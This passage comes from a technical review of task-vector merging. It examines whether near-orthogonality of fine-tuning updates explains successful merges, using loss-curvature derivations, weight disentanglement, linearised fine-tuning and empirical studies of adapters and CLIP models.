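| Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Search | | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| E-commerce | | | 0.98 |

*ACLArena* explains that the last two vectors are almost parallel because the last stage added little to the training they share, and it warns against reading the large cosines as task similarity.

One can check how far the explanation goes. Let $v_j$ and $v_k$ be the total changes after an earlier and a later stage. If everything added in between is orthogonal to $v_j$, then $v_j\cdot v_k = \|v_j\|^2$, and

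$$\cos(v_j, v_k) = \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|v_k\|}.$$

If every stage is orthogonal to all the training before it, the cosines must multiply along the chain. The cosine between search and instructions should then be 0.57 × 0.98 = 0.56, which agrees with the measured 0.57. The cosine between mathematics and e-commerce should be 0.22 × 0.57 = 0.13, but the measured value is about 0.08, so the e-commerce stage as a whole can't have been orthogonal to the training before it. If it was orthogonal to the mathematics stage, its cosine with the total weight change up to the end of the search stage was about 0.24.

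This seems to conflict with the finding that the isolated increments have cosines of at most 0.004, probably because the isolated vectors cover only part of the training. *ACLArena* describes them as each domain's reinforcement-learning increment, the change from rewarding good answers. The search and e-commerce stages each began with another phase, in which the model imitated successful transcripts of tool use in a common format. The paper describes such imitation updates as broader and more consistent in direction than the reinforcement-learning ones. The 0.004 figure apparently leaves out the imitation phases, which may well have moved the weights in related directions.

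The increments are also not independently fine-tuned task vectors, because each stage began from different weights. *ACLArena* did train four experts separately, each starting from the original base. Their weight changes point in different directions in a two-dimensional projection, but this doesn't measure the angles between them in the full space.

Training stages also changed the model's scores a lot on tasks they did not train. The e-commerce stage cut its score on Natural Questions, a search-based quiz, from 45.2 to 14.6, and its score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition from 23.3 to 6.0. The final stage, instruction training, then raised the Natural Questions score by 19 points to 33.5 and lowered the customer-service score from 34.0 to 29.6. That stage used only reinforcement learning and was almost orthogonal to the earlier training by both measures above. Here a nearly orthogonal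 change had large effects on other tasks, although the stages were trained in sequence rather than added as separate vectors.

In *DivMerge*, Touayouch and colleagues interpret small cosines as a sign that the tasks can coexist in one model, whereas *ACLArena* uses them to support the view that the tasks pull the model in distinct and potentially conflicting directions. A right angle is compatible with both interpretations, so the cosine doesn't show which is correct.

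### When small differences carry information

Cosines can vary with what the models learned even when they are all close to zero. Pulici and colleagues trained 150 adapters, each on one Wikipedia article and a set of questions and answers about it. The articles came from six fields, with 25 from each. All 11,175 pairs of adapters had cosines between 0.004 and 0.013, a range too narrow to show up as different shades on a plot coloured from −1 to 1.

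Yet on average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from its own field, compared with 16% expected by chance. Pulici and colleagues scale the update to each matrix to length 1 before measuring distance, so their distance ranks pairs in the same order as the mean cosine. Adapters also formed groups within fields, based on these small differences. The economics adapters split into one group on topics such as central banking and inflation, and another on topics such as game theory and market structure.

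The relation is much weaker for individual pairs. Across all pairs, the distance between adapters had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the difference in meaning between the articles. The correlation was above 0.25 for three other language models. On the main model, it rose to about 0.30 in a held-out test using only the most informative layers, which were in the final third of the network.

To separate the effect of an article's text from that of its questions, Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on one article's text and a different article's questions. Distances between the adapters correlated with the text (0.22) but hardly with the questions (0.03). This is expected, because most of the training signal came from predicting the article text.

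A similar effect may explain part of the dialogue-game result. Momentè and colleagues made the training data for two-player games by splitting each transcript into the conversation each player saw. The data for a game's two roles therefore share much of their subject matter and wording, whether or not the roles need the same skill.

Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, study a much more varied collection of 309 fine-tuning tasks and reach a more negative conclusion, that the cosine between task vectors "carries little information about task structure". They wanted to divide a training budget among these tasks without using it on near-duplicates. Instead of the cosine, they measure how well a model fine-tuned on one task predicts the correct answers for another, relative to a model fine-tuned on that other task, and average over both directions.

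These findings may be compatible. The document adapters were all trained with the same recipe, including rank, number of steps and prompt format, and were compared matrix by matrix. Their cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.0012. In a varied collection, differences in format or amount of training could easily produce larger variations unrelated to the tasks' content. Differences in the third decimal place can therefore be informative in a careful comparison without being reliable in an arbitrary collection of models.

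Even when a cosine reflects subject matter, it doesn't necessarily predict which model will be useful. For each of 30 documents, Pulici and colleagues searched 120 other adapters for the one nearest to the document's own. The nearest adapter came from the same field as the document in 26 cases, compared with five expected by chance. They then tested recall by asking the model to fill in a missing fact without seeing the document. The nearest adapter scored 0.435 and a random one 0.415, a difference well within the uncertainty. The test gives no good evidence that choosing the nearest adapter improves recall, though 30 documents are too few to rule out a benefit.

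Among the game specialists, a larger cosine can go with either help or harm. The highest of the five listed cosines, 0.129, is between a role that describes a grid of characters and a role that asks questions to find out whether two grids match. Training on either role improved play in the other, by 10.0 and 6.9 points. The next highest, 0.074, is between the two roles in Taboo, where training on either role worsened play in the other, by 13.3 and 12.5 points. Another pair, with a cosine of 0.023, gained 20.0 points in one direction and lost 12.9 in the other, a difference that no symmetric measure could capture. Five selected pairs are too few to estimate a correlation.

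### Nearly orthogonal adapters that do the same thing

The document adapters also show how much behaviour two nearly orthogonal updates can share. Pulici and colleagues compared each document's own adapter with random adapters trained on other documents, using two tests. In the open-book test, the model answered questions about the document with the document in its prompt. In the other test, it filled in missing facts without the document.

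In the open-book test, a random adapter achieved 82% of the document's own adapter's improvement over the base model. In the recall test it achieved 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. So any two adapters largely share one behaviour, extracting an answer from a supplied text in the expected format, but differ in the facts they hold. Their mean cosine is only 0.0066, so two adapters can be nearly orthogonal and still do mostly the same thing in the open-book test.

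Merging the nearly orthogonal adapters still lost most of the facts. With 16 or more documents, merges kept 87% to 89% of the open-book improvement but only 12% to 16% of the recall improvement, and the uncertainty ranges for recall included zero. A single adapter of the same rank, trained on all the documents together, kept 94% of the recall improvement, so one adapter had enough capacity for the facts. Interference is not necessarily the cause of the loss. The merges gave each of $N$ adapters a weight of about $1/N$, so each document's facts entered at a sixteenth of their trained strength or less, while the shared reading behaviour could build up across adapters.

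### Length

The cosine between two task vectors does not depend on their lengths, but the direction of their sum does. If two orthogonal vectors have lengths 5 and 1, their plain sum points almost exactly along the longer one, with a cosine of 0.98 to it and 0.20 to the shorter one.

Lengths this unequal do occur. We can estimate them from the cosines in *ACLArena* if we assume that the later stages were orthogonal to the mathematics stage. If the mathematics stage moved the weights a distance of 1, the model was about 4.5 from the original base after the search stage and about 12.5 after the e-commerce stage. The instruction stage then moved the weights about a fifth as far as the total change up to that point.

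Those distances are a poor measure of how much the model learned. The short mathematics stage raised the AIME score from 6.5 to 25.8. The instruction stage, also a small step, raised the score on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 41.3 to 84.8. The models before and after the instruction stage therefore differ by more than 43 points on one test, although their task vectors have a cosine of 0.98. Scaling every task vector to the same length would stop the longest from dominating a sum, but it wouldn't ensure that each has the same effect on behaviour.

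Pulici and colleagues scaled every matrix update to length 1 before computing the distances between adapters, so these distances can't show how far each adapter moved in training. After this scaling, any two sets of nearly orthogonal updates to 224 matrices are about $\sqrt{448} \approx 21.2$ apart. Pulici and colleagues argue that the adapters with swapped texts moved as far as the ordinary ones, because the average distance between two adapters was 21.09 in one group and 21.10 in the other. But these averages only confirm that the adapters in both groups are nearly orthogonal.

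In practice, people account for the lengths of task vectors through the scaling coefficients. *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) studies merging on CLIP benchmarks of 8, 14 and 20 image datasets, and on the DUNE benchmark, whose four tasks are labelling the regions of an image, estimating depth, locating a camera and reconstructing human bodies. These four tasks have different training losses, so there is no reason to expect their task vectors to be equally long.

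One method chooses coefficients by comparing the merged model's internal features with each specialist's on 128 unlabelled images per task. On the CLIP benchmarks, the merged models it selected were about as accurate as those chosen by full evaluation.

### Where the description holds

Task vectors can fairly be called nearly orthogonal when the models share a base and are trained separately on different data, and when the cosine is taken over the whole update or averaged over matrices. The largest exception with a published number is the pair of grid games, at 82.6 degrees, which most people would still call close to a right angle.

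Task vectors from repeated runs on the same task are not nearly orthogonal, at least for the CLIP adapters, where a cosine similarity of 0.424 corresponds to 65 degrees. Vectors can also be far from orthogonal when one contains the other; the last two stages in *ACLArena* are 11 degrees apart. Even nearly orthogonal vectors can be more related than two random ones. The least similar pair of document adapters had a cosine similarity of 0.004, which was still 192 standard deviations above the value for random updates. The game specialists' vectors are close to 90 degrees apart, but their strongest input directions overlap about 160 times as much as random ones would.

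## When theory says that two edits will not disturb each other

The cosines in the last section describe positions in weight space, but anyone who merges two models cares about the loss, the number that training lowers and that is high when the model does a task badly. We can approximate the loss near a given set of weights from its slope and curvature, then work out how a second edit changes it. The ordinary angle between two edits governs their interaction only if the loss curves equally in every direction. If the model has finished learning task B, the harm that edit A does to task B does not depend on the angle.

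### Expanding the loss around the base model

Let $L_B$ be the loss on task B and $g$ its gradient at the base weights $\theta_0$. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, which records how the slope along each weight changes as each other weight moves. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights,

$$L_B(\theta_0+\delta) \approx L_B(\theta_0) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

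Setting $\delta = \tau_A + \tau_B$ and multiplying out gives

$$L_B(\theta_0+\tau_A+\tau_B) \approx L_B(\theta_0) + \big[g\cdot\tau_A + \tfrac12\tau_A^\top H\tau_A\big] + \big[g\cdot\tau_B + \tfrac12\tau_B^\top H\tau_B\big] + \tau_A^\top H\tau_B.$$

The bracketed terms are each edit's separate effect on task B. The last term, $\tau_A^\top H\tau_B$, is the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. One can also measure it without derivatives by taking the loss with both edits, subtracting the loss with each edit alone, and adding the base model's loss.

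If $H = cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the interaction is $c\,(\tau_A\cdot\tau_B)$, which is zero exactly when the edits are orthogonal. The geometric explanation is correct in this case, but the case requires the loss to curve equally along every weight, and changing one weight must not affect the slope along another.

Two weights are enough to show what happens otherwise. Let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tau_A = (1, 0),$$

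and suppose that training on B has reached the lowest point of a quadratic loss, where the loss is 0. The table compares two possible task vectors for B.

| $\tau_B$ | Cosine with $\tau_A$ | Interaction | Loss on B: base | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(-0.9, 1)$ | −0.67 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.595 | 0 | 0.5 |

The edits $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are orthogonal and change different weights, yet they interact strongly. Raising the first weight has nearly the same effect on this loss as raising the second, so A alone gives most of B's improvement, cutting the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Applying both edits overshoots and brings the loss back to 0.5. The edits $(1,0)$ and $(-0.9,1)$ are 132 degrees apart but don't interact. In this second pair, A raises the loss by 0.5 whether or not B is present.

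### Expanding around a model already trained on B

The absence of interaction doesn't make A harmless, as the second row shows. To get the harm directly, expand the loss around the specialist $\theta_B = \theta_0 + \tau_B$:

$$L_B(\theta_B+\tau_A) - L_B(\theta_B) \approx \nabla L_B(\theta_B)\cdot\tau_A + \tfrac12\,\tau_A^\top H_B\,\tau_A.$$

If training on B has converged, the gradient at $\theta_B$ is zero and only $\tfrac12\tau_A^\top H_B\tau_A$ remains. This term does not contain $\tau_B$, so the angle between A and B does not appear in it either. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026), a preprint on models that learn one task after another, gives an exact version for any twice-differentiable loss. It replaces $H_B$ with an average of the curvature along the straight line from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_B+\tau_A$, weighted more heavily near $\theta_B$.

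The two expansions agree. When the loss is quadratic and B has converged, $g = -H\tau_B$, so A's first-order effect on task B is $g\cdot\tau_A = -\tau_A^\top H\tau_B$. This cancels the interaction, $\tau_A^\top H\tau_B$. B's own training has already achieved any gain that A could have contributed to task B. Both rows of the table therefore end at 0.5.

How much A harms B depends on the curvature of B's loss along A's direction. In the example, an edit of length 1 would raise the loss by 0.05 along $(1,-1)$ and by 0.95 along $(1,1)$. In expectation, a random direction has the average curvature, which is positive at a minimum of the loss unless the loss is completely flat. This fits Altaf's experiment, in which random matrices effectively orthogonal to the real update still ruined a model's mathematical ability.

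In practice people scale task vectors down, and then the angle matters again. With coefficients $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, and the same quadratic loss,

$$L_B \approx L_B(\theta_B) + \tfrac12\lambda_A^2\,\tau_A^\top H\tau_A - \lambda_A(1-\lambda_B)\,\tau_A^\top H\tau_B + \tfrac12(1-\lambda_B)^2\,\tau_B^\top H\tau_B.$$

When $\lambda_B$ is below 1, a positive $\tau_A^\top H\tau_B$ lowers the loss, because adding A restores part of what scaling by $\lambda_B$ removed from B. At the coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5 that worked well for Ilharco and colleagues, this calculation predicts a lower loss for edits that agree than for edits at a right angle.

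Orthogonal edits can merge badly even when the loss curves equally in every direction. Suppose $H = I$ and both task vectors have length 1. The base model's loss on B is then 0.5 higher than the specialist's. Adding both edits at full strength also gives an excess loss of 0.5, whatever the angle between them, so the merged model is no better on B than the base model. At half strength the excess loss is $\tfrac14(1-\cos)$, which is 0.25 for orthogonal edits and 0 for identical ones. Real merges do much better than this, so the loss on one task must be nearly flat in most of the directions in which other tasks move the weights.

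### How the inputs shape the curvature

A single linear layer shows where such flat directions come from. The layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. Adding A's update $\Delta_A$ changes the output by $\Delta_A x$, so how much A disturbs task B depends on which inputs task B supplies. The average squared disturbance is

$$\mathbb{E}_B\,\|\Delta_A x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Delta_A\,\Sigma_B\,\Delta_A^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathbb{E}_B[xx^\top].$$

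If B's inputs average to zero, $\Sigma_B$ is their covariance. An update of any size has no effect on task B if it responds only to directions in which B's inputs never vary. B's own update $\Delta_B$ does not appear in the formula.

The average inner product of the two output changes on B's inputs, $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta_A\Sigma_B\Delta_B^\top)$, measures how closely the two updates' effects align. It is proportional to the ordinary inner product for all pairs of updates only if $\Sigma_B$ is a multiple of the identity. For the earlier orthogonal pair, $e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$ and $e_1e_1^\top - e_2e_2^\top$, the cosine between the output changes is 0.98 if the first input coordinate has a mean square of 0.99 and the second 0.01.

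Störk applies this geometry to merging. In his setting, a fixed network computes features of the input, and each task trains only a linear layer on top. The loss is the squared error, and every task has a solution that fits it perfectly apart from noise. Adding all the task vectors at full strength then raises the loss on task $t$ by exactly

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{s\neq t}\tau_s\Big)^{\!\top}\Sigma_t\Big(\sum_{s\neq t}\tau_s\Big),$$

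where $\Sigma_t$ now describes the features of task $t$'s inputs. Störk concludes that merging should use the inner product defined by $\Sigma_t$, and that ordinary orthogonality is the special case in which $\Sigma_t$ is a multiple of the identity.

In that case the inner product reduces to the ordinary one, but a zero inner product does not guarantee a harmless merge. Störk calls edits "Σ-orthogonal" when $\Sigma_t\tau_s = 0$, meaning that the edit for task $s$ does not change the outputs for task $t$'s inputs. This condition is stricter than a zero inner product. If $\Sigma_t$ is a non-zero multiple of the identity, only an edit of length zero meets it, and two edits that are orthogonal in the ordinary sense still harm each other.

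In simulations with 160 pairs of random tasks, the formula for a linear layer matched the measured harm to machine precision, as an exact identity should. For deep networks, a prediction that holds the curvature fixed was much less accurate, with correlations as low as about 0.4. Störk also merged five models that used fixed random features, each trained on handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The merge based on $\Sigma_t$ reached 88.5% accuracy, against 90.3% for separate models. Its remaining loss was 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge that used ordinary Euclidean geometry. These results support the data-based measure well in small models with fixed features, but much more weakly in large networks where every layer changes.

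If two tasks need different values along the same direction, no single set of weights satisfies both. In one simulated conflict, ordinary training on a second task raised the first task's loss by 13.94. Confining the second task to directions that the first didn't use kept the first task's loss from rising, but left the second task with a loss of 13.94.

### Weight disentanglement

Störk also states the result in terms of outputs. For a squared loss and a model of any architecture that fits task B perfectly, the harm from any further change to the model is half the mean squared change in its outputs on B's inputs. A change is therefore harmless if and only if it leaves those outputs unchanged.

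*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* had made much the same condition the definition of successful task arithmetic in 2023. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output, and suppose that each task $t$ has its own set of possible inputs $\mathcal{D}_t$, with no overlap between tasks. The model is weight disentangled for a set of task vectors if, over a chosen range of coefficients,

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_s\lambda_s\tau_s\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{D}_t,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks.}\end{cases}$$

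The merged model behaves as if it contained only the traffic-sign edit when given a traffic sign, and like the base model when given an unrelated picture. The definition doesn't involve the angle between task vectors or require outputs to change linearly with the weights. It also doesn't require accuracy, since a disentangled model can still do badly on a task if the edit for that task is poor.

To measure how close two tasks come to this ideal, the paper uses the disentanglement error:

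$$\xi(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t),\; f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_1\tau_1+\lambda_2\tau_2)\big)\Big].$$

For a classifier, dist is 1 when the two models choose different classes and 0 when they agree. The error is then the sum of two disagreement rates and ranges from 0 to 2. Computing it requires inputs from both tasks but no labels. It doesn't measure the other half of the definition, that the model's outputs stay the same on inputs outside both tasks. For a CLIP ViT-B/32 model, the error was small near the base weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1, which helps explain why the best coefficients are usually below 1.

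A model with one output and two weights shows that neither orthogonality nor disentanglement implies the other. Its output is the inner product of the weights and the input. Task A's inputs are non-zero multiples of $(1,0)$, and task B's are non-zero multiples of $(1,1)$. The edits $\tau_A = (1,-1)$ and $\tau_B = (0,1)$ are perfectly disentangled, because each has an inner product of 0 with the other task's inputs, but their cosine is −0.71. If the edits are instead $\tau_A = (1,0)$ and $\tau_B = (0,1)$, they are orthogonal, but $\tau_A$ changes the output on B's input $(1,1)$ by 1.

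The requirement that tasks have separate inputs is restrictive. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases* that it does not hold even in the standard image benchmarks. It fits preferences even less well, because caution and brevity both apply to every prompt. Touayouch and colleagues keep the requirement when they adapt the definition to merging methods in general.

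Disentanglement also seems to depend on pretraining. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* repeated the addition experiment from randomly initialised weights, the ViT-B/32 specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. These task vectors shared a starting point and had as many dimensions as the pretrained ones, so neither property is enough to make addition work.

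### Linearised fine-tuning

If a network's outputs changed linearly with its weights, the effects of several edits would simply add. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tests whether this explains task arithmetic, using the network's first-order approximation at the base weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\,\theta_0+\tau) = f(x;\theta_0) + \tau\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradient here is of the output, not the loss. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. Post-hoc linearisation inserts task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into $f_{\text{lin}}$. Linearised fine-tuning trains $f_{\text{lin}}$ itself, so that the task vectors suit the approximation from the start.

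Linearity alone doesn't prevent one edit from disturbing another task. Edit A leaves B's outputs unchanged only if $\tau_A$ is orthogonal to the output gradient at every one of B's inputs. For a model with one output, we can work out how this relates to the cosine between task vectors. Plain gradient descent on $f_{\text{lin}}$ moves the weights only along the gradients at the training inputs, so $\tau_B = \sum_n\beta_n\nabla_\theta f(x_n;\theta_0)$ for some numbers $\beta_n$, where the $x_n$ are B's training inputs. Therefore

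$$\tau_A\cdot\tau_B = \sum_n \beta_n\,\big[\tau_A\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_n;\theta_0)\big].$$

Each bracket is the change that A makes to the output on one of B's training inputs. If A changes none of them, the task vectors are orthogonal. But the reverse doesn't follow, because orthogonality only makes a weighted sum of the changes zero. With two training inputs and equal weights $\beta_n$, A could raise one output by 5 and lower the other by 5, and the cosine would be exactly 0. (The disentangled pair with a cosine of −0.71 doesn't contradict this. Gradient descent on B's inputs would have moved the weights along $(1,1)$, not $(0,1)$.)

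In this linear model, a stronger kind of orthogonality would keep each edit from affecting the other task: the gradient at every one of A's inputs would have to be orthogonal to the gradient at every one of B's. The paper proves a related result for models that represent each task with functions that are zero on the other tasks' inputs. In a CLIP model trained on satellite images, the functions in use were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars. Orthogonal task vectors would be a by-product of this separation, and *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* likewise traces orthogonality and disentanglement to a common cause.

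The experiments show that the linear approximation does not fully describe ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, after adding the vectors for the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used.

| Fine-tuning and network used for the merge | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without edits | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, ordinary network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
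| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised network | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Linearised fine-tuning, linearised network | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

Inserting task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearised network significantly reduced accuracy on single tasks and lowered merged accuracy by about 10 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy would have changed little if fine-tuning had stayed where the linear approximation is accurate, so the non-linear part of the network's response contributes both to what each specialist learns and to what remains after merging. This also counts against near-linearity, the alternative in the appendix by Ilharco and colleagues, as a complete explanation of addition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a thesis by one of the researchers who ran these experiments, retains this conclusion.

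The linearised networks were nevertheless more disentangled. With ordinary task vectors, the merged ViT-B/32 kept 76.5% of its specialists' accuracy in the ordinary network and 81.9% in the linearised one, though the linearised specialists were less accurate. Training the linearised network directly closed most of the gap in specialist accuracy and gave the best merged models. Linearity evidently helps, even though ordinary task arithmetic doesn't depend on it alone.

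The failure of the linear approximation also gives reason to doubt the loss expansions above. If the network's response changes over the distance that fine-tuning covers, the curvature at the base model may differ from the curvature at the specialist. The expansions show which quantities matter, but they may therefore predict the size of the harm poorly.

### A derivation that orthogonality is enough

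*Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* reaches the opposite conclusion and claims to prove that task vectors should be orthogonal to minimise interference. It defines the merging gap as the extra loss on a task when other edits join its own. For two tasks, the gap on B is

$$G_B = L_B(\theta_0+\lambda_A\tau_A+\lambda_B\tau_B) - L_B(\theta_0+\lambda_B\tau_B).$$

The derivation expands both losses around the base model and drops the second-order terms, on the ground that task vectors are small. This leaves $G_B \approx \lambda_A\,(g\cdot\tau_A)$. It then replaces the gradient $g$ by $k\tau_B$, where $k$ is a negative number, because a task vector is an accumulation of gradient steps. The result is

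$$G_B \approx k\,\lambda_A\,(\tau_A\cdot\tau_B),$$

which is zero when the task vectors are orthogonal.

The derivation depends on replacing $g$ with $k\tau_B$. This is exact after a single step of plain gradient descent, and Crisostomi's argument that a task vector approximates a gradient gives it some support beyond that. But if B has converged on a quadratic loss, then $g = -H\tau_B$, which is a multiple of $\tau_B$ only if $\tau_B$ is an eigenvector of $H$. That holds for every possible task vector only when $H$ is a multiple of the identity, so the derivation in effect assumes the one geometry in which the ordinary angle is the right measure.

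Dropping the second-order terms causes a separate problem. For a converged task at full strength, the first-order term the derivation keeps is exactly the negative of the interaction it drops. In the earlier example with $\tau_A = (1,0)$ and $\tau_B = (0,1)$, the first-order term predicts a gap of −0.9, which would take the loss from 0 to an impossible −0.9. Replacing the gradient changes the prediction to 0, but the actual gap is 0.5.

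Under the formula, orthogonality doesn't minimise the loss either. Since $k$ is negative, a positive cosine makes the gap negative, so the merged model does better on B than the specialist. A right angle makes the gap zero, which is the paper's stated goal of keeping each task's performance the same. The paper cites as partial support earlier observations that smaller positive cosines go with better merging, but its formula predicts the reverse.

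### Bounds built from lengths and cosines

Zeng and colleagues take a more careful route. They assume that each specialist has converged, so they expand around the fine-tuned model, where the gradient is zero. They also assume that no task vector has a squared length above $C$, that no pair has an absolute cosine above $\varepsilon$, and that the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. If $M$ is the largest curvature of task $i$'s loss in any direction, their theorem bounds the harm from merging:

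$$L_i(\theta_{\text{merged}}) - L_i(\theta_i) \le MC(1+\varepsilon).$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound only slightly. The bound is $MC$ when the edits are exactly orthogonal and $2MC$ at the worst possible angles. Reducing the largest cosine from 0.05 to 0 lowers it by less than 5%, whereas halving the squared lengths halves it. The same assumptions also limit the base model's excess loss to $MC/2$, a step that Zeng and colleagues use in another proof. The bound for a merge of perfectly orthogonal edits is therefore twice the bound for the base model, so it can't show that merging helps.

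The most important assumption here replaces the whole Hessian with its largest curvature, which treats every direction as the worst one. The bound remains valid but ignores which directions are flat for which task. The theorem also limits the sum of the coefficients, so it doesn't cover merges of eight vectors with coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5, which add up to 2.4 to 4.

Even when curvature is equal in every direction, the bound penalizes similarity because it ignores the sign of the cosine. Averaging two task vectors of squared length $C$ and cosine $c$ puts the merged model at a squared distance of $\tfrac12C(1-c)$ from each specialist, so a positive cosine brings it closer to both. Zeng and colleagues use this effect in another theorem, about reusing edits on a new task, where the bound falls as the inner product between the old and new task vectors rises.

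Their illustration of the bound is also very loose. It uses illustrative rather than measured constants, $M = 1$, $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which give a bound of 4.8. They compare this with measured increases in loss of 0.12 to 1.11 on seven image tasks and 5.02 on scene recognition, the last of which is slightly above 4.8. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers, a digit classifier that guesses evenly among the ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so a bound of 4.8 would allow a merged model to do no better than guessing.

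Zeng and colleagues averaged the MNIST task vector with each of the others, all of similar length, and MNIST's loss rose more when the other task also involved digits. The distance calculation predicts the opposite, so equal curvature can't fully explain the result. This may be because an edit for house numbers changes the outputs on handwritten digits far more than an edit for satellite images does. If so, the cosine would be a rough sign that the tasks use the same features, rather than the cause of the harm.

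They also report a merge that failed despite very low cosines, and attribute the failure to the vectors' length. Two pretrained CLIP checkpoints lay about 314 apart, while fine-tuning moved each by only about 2. Merging task vectors from one checkpoint gave an average accuracy of 70.8%, but taking half of them from the other checkpoint cut it to 59.9%. This evidence is imperfect because the low cosines are between vectors measured from their own base models, whereas the merge measured the other checkpoint's vectors from the wrong base. Those vectors all contain the long gap between the checkpoints, so they must be almost parallel to one another.

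Comparing curvature avoids this problem. The two checkpoints gave task vectors with similar lengths and cosines, but different largest curvatures. When Zeng and colleagues merged the texture task with each of the others, the checkpoint with the larger curvature consistently lost more. Two checkpoints are a small sample, but the result matches what the expansion around the specialist predicts. The angles alone would not have shown the difference.

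## Does the angle predict how well a merged model performs?

If task vectors add well because they are nearly orthogonal, pairs closer to a right angle should merge better. Ilharco and colleagues did not test this, but several later studies did. A study of three pairs of adapters found the expected pattern. Studies with more merges found that the cosine between task vectors barely predicts how well they merge, though these studies disagree about what does.

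### Three pairs of adapters

The best evidence that the angle predicts a merged model's performance comes from *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, by Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025). They trained rank-4 LoRA adapters for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights, on questions and answers about mathematics, medicine and finance. They then added the adapters in pairs and compared each sum with a single adapter trained on both datasets. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 439 means the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 439 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. As the predictor, they used the root mean square of the cosines in the 36 adapted matrices.

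| Pair | Cosine (root mean square) | Perplexity, joint training | Perplexity, sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.0514 | 482.87 | 438.94 | −9.1% |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.0583 | 93.83 | 98.09 | +4.5% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.0708 | 205.62 | 262.29 | +27.6% |

The further a pair is from a right angle, the worse its sum does relative to joint training. The three points lie almost exactly on a line (correlation 0.9998), but Cao, Truong and Lizarraga caution that three points are too few to generalise from. If angle and performance were unrelated, three pairs would still fall in the expected order one time in six. A fit this close would be rare by chance under the usual assumptions, but those include independent points, and each adapter here appears in two of the three pairs.

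The line can be tested on their other results, for which they trained adapters on two domains at once and added the adapter for the remaining domain. These combinations had cosines of 0.0714, 0.0824 and 0.0872, for which the line predicts perplexity increases of 29%, 50% and 59%. The actual increases were 87%, 52% and 104%, and their correlation with the predictions was only 0.11. Cao, Truong and Lizarraga suggest that the two-domain adapter had to fit both domains into rank 4, while the third domain had a rank-4 adapter to itself. If so, the way capacity was divided among the domains affected perplexity more than the angle did.

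The outcome also depends on how well the jointly trained adapters performed, and their perplexity ranged from 94 to 483. The sum of the mathematics and medicine adapters looks good partly because the jointly trained adapter for that pair was so poor. A sum of two rank-4 adapters can have rank 8, twice the rank of the jointly trained adapter.

### Alignment with the merged update

*No Task Left Behind* tests a different cosine on the eight CLIP tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used. After merging the eight models by task arithmetic, it measures how much of fine-tuning's gain each task kept:

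$$\frac{\text{merged accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{specialist accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

It then compares this share with the cosine between the task's vector and the sum of all eight vectors, and finds no clear correlation.

That cosine is not the angle between two tasks. If $S$ is the sum of the task vectors,

$$\cos(\tau_t, S) = \frac{\|\tau_t\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq t}\tau_t\cdot\tau_j}{\|\tau_t\|\,\|S\|}.$$

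For exactly orthogonal vectors this is $\|\tau_t\|/\|S\|$, which depends only on lengths (and equals $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the lengths are equal). When the vectors aren't orthogonal, it also rises with the task's total similarity to the others. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that tasks resembling the rest of the merge lose the most performance. It doesn't test whether a pair with a smaller cosine merges better.

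The paper does find a strong predictor, based on the main directions of each weight update. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term responds to one input direction and changes the output in one direction, with a strength called its singular value. Let $\Delta_t$ be task $t$'s update to a matrix and $\Delta_M$ the merged update. The method takes the $k$ strongest output directions of $\Delta_M$, choosing the smallest $k$ for which they reproduce $\Delta_M$ with an error of at most 5% of its length. If the columns of $U_k$ are these directions, the subspace alignment ratio is

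$$\frac{\|U_kU_k^\top\Delta_t\|}{\|\Delta_t\|}.$$

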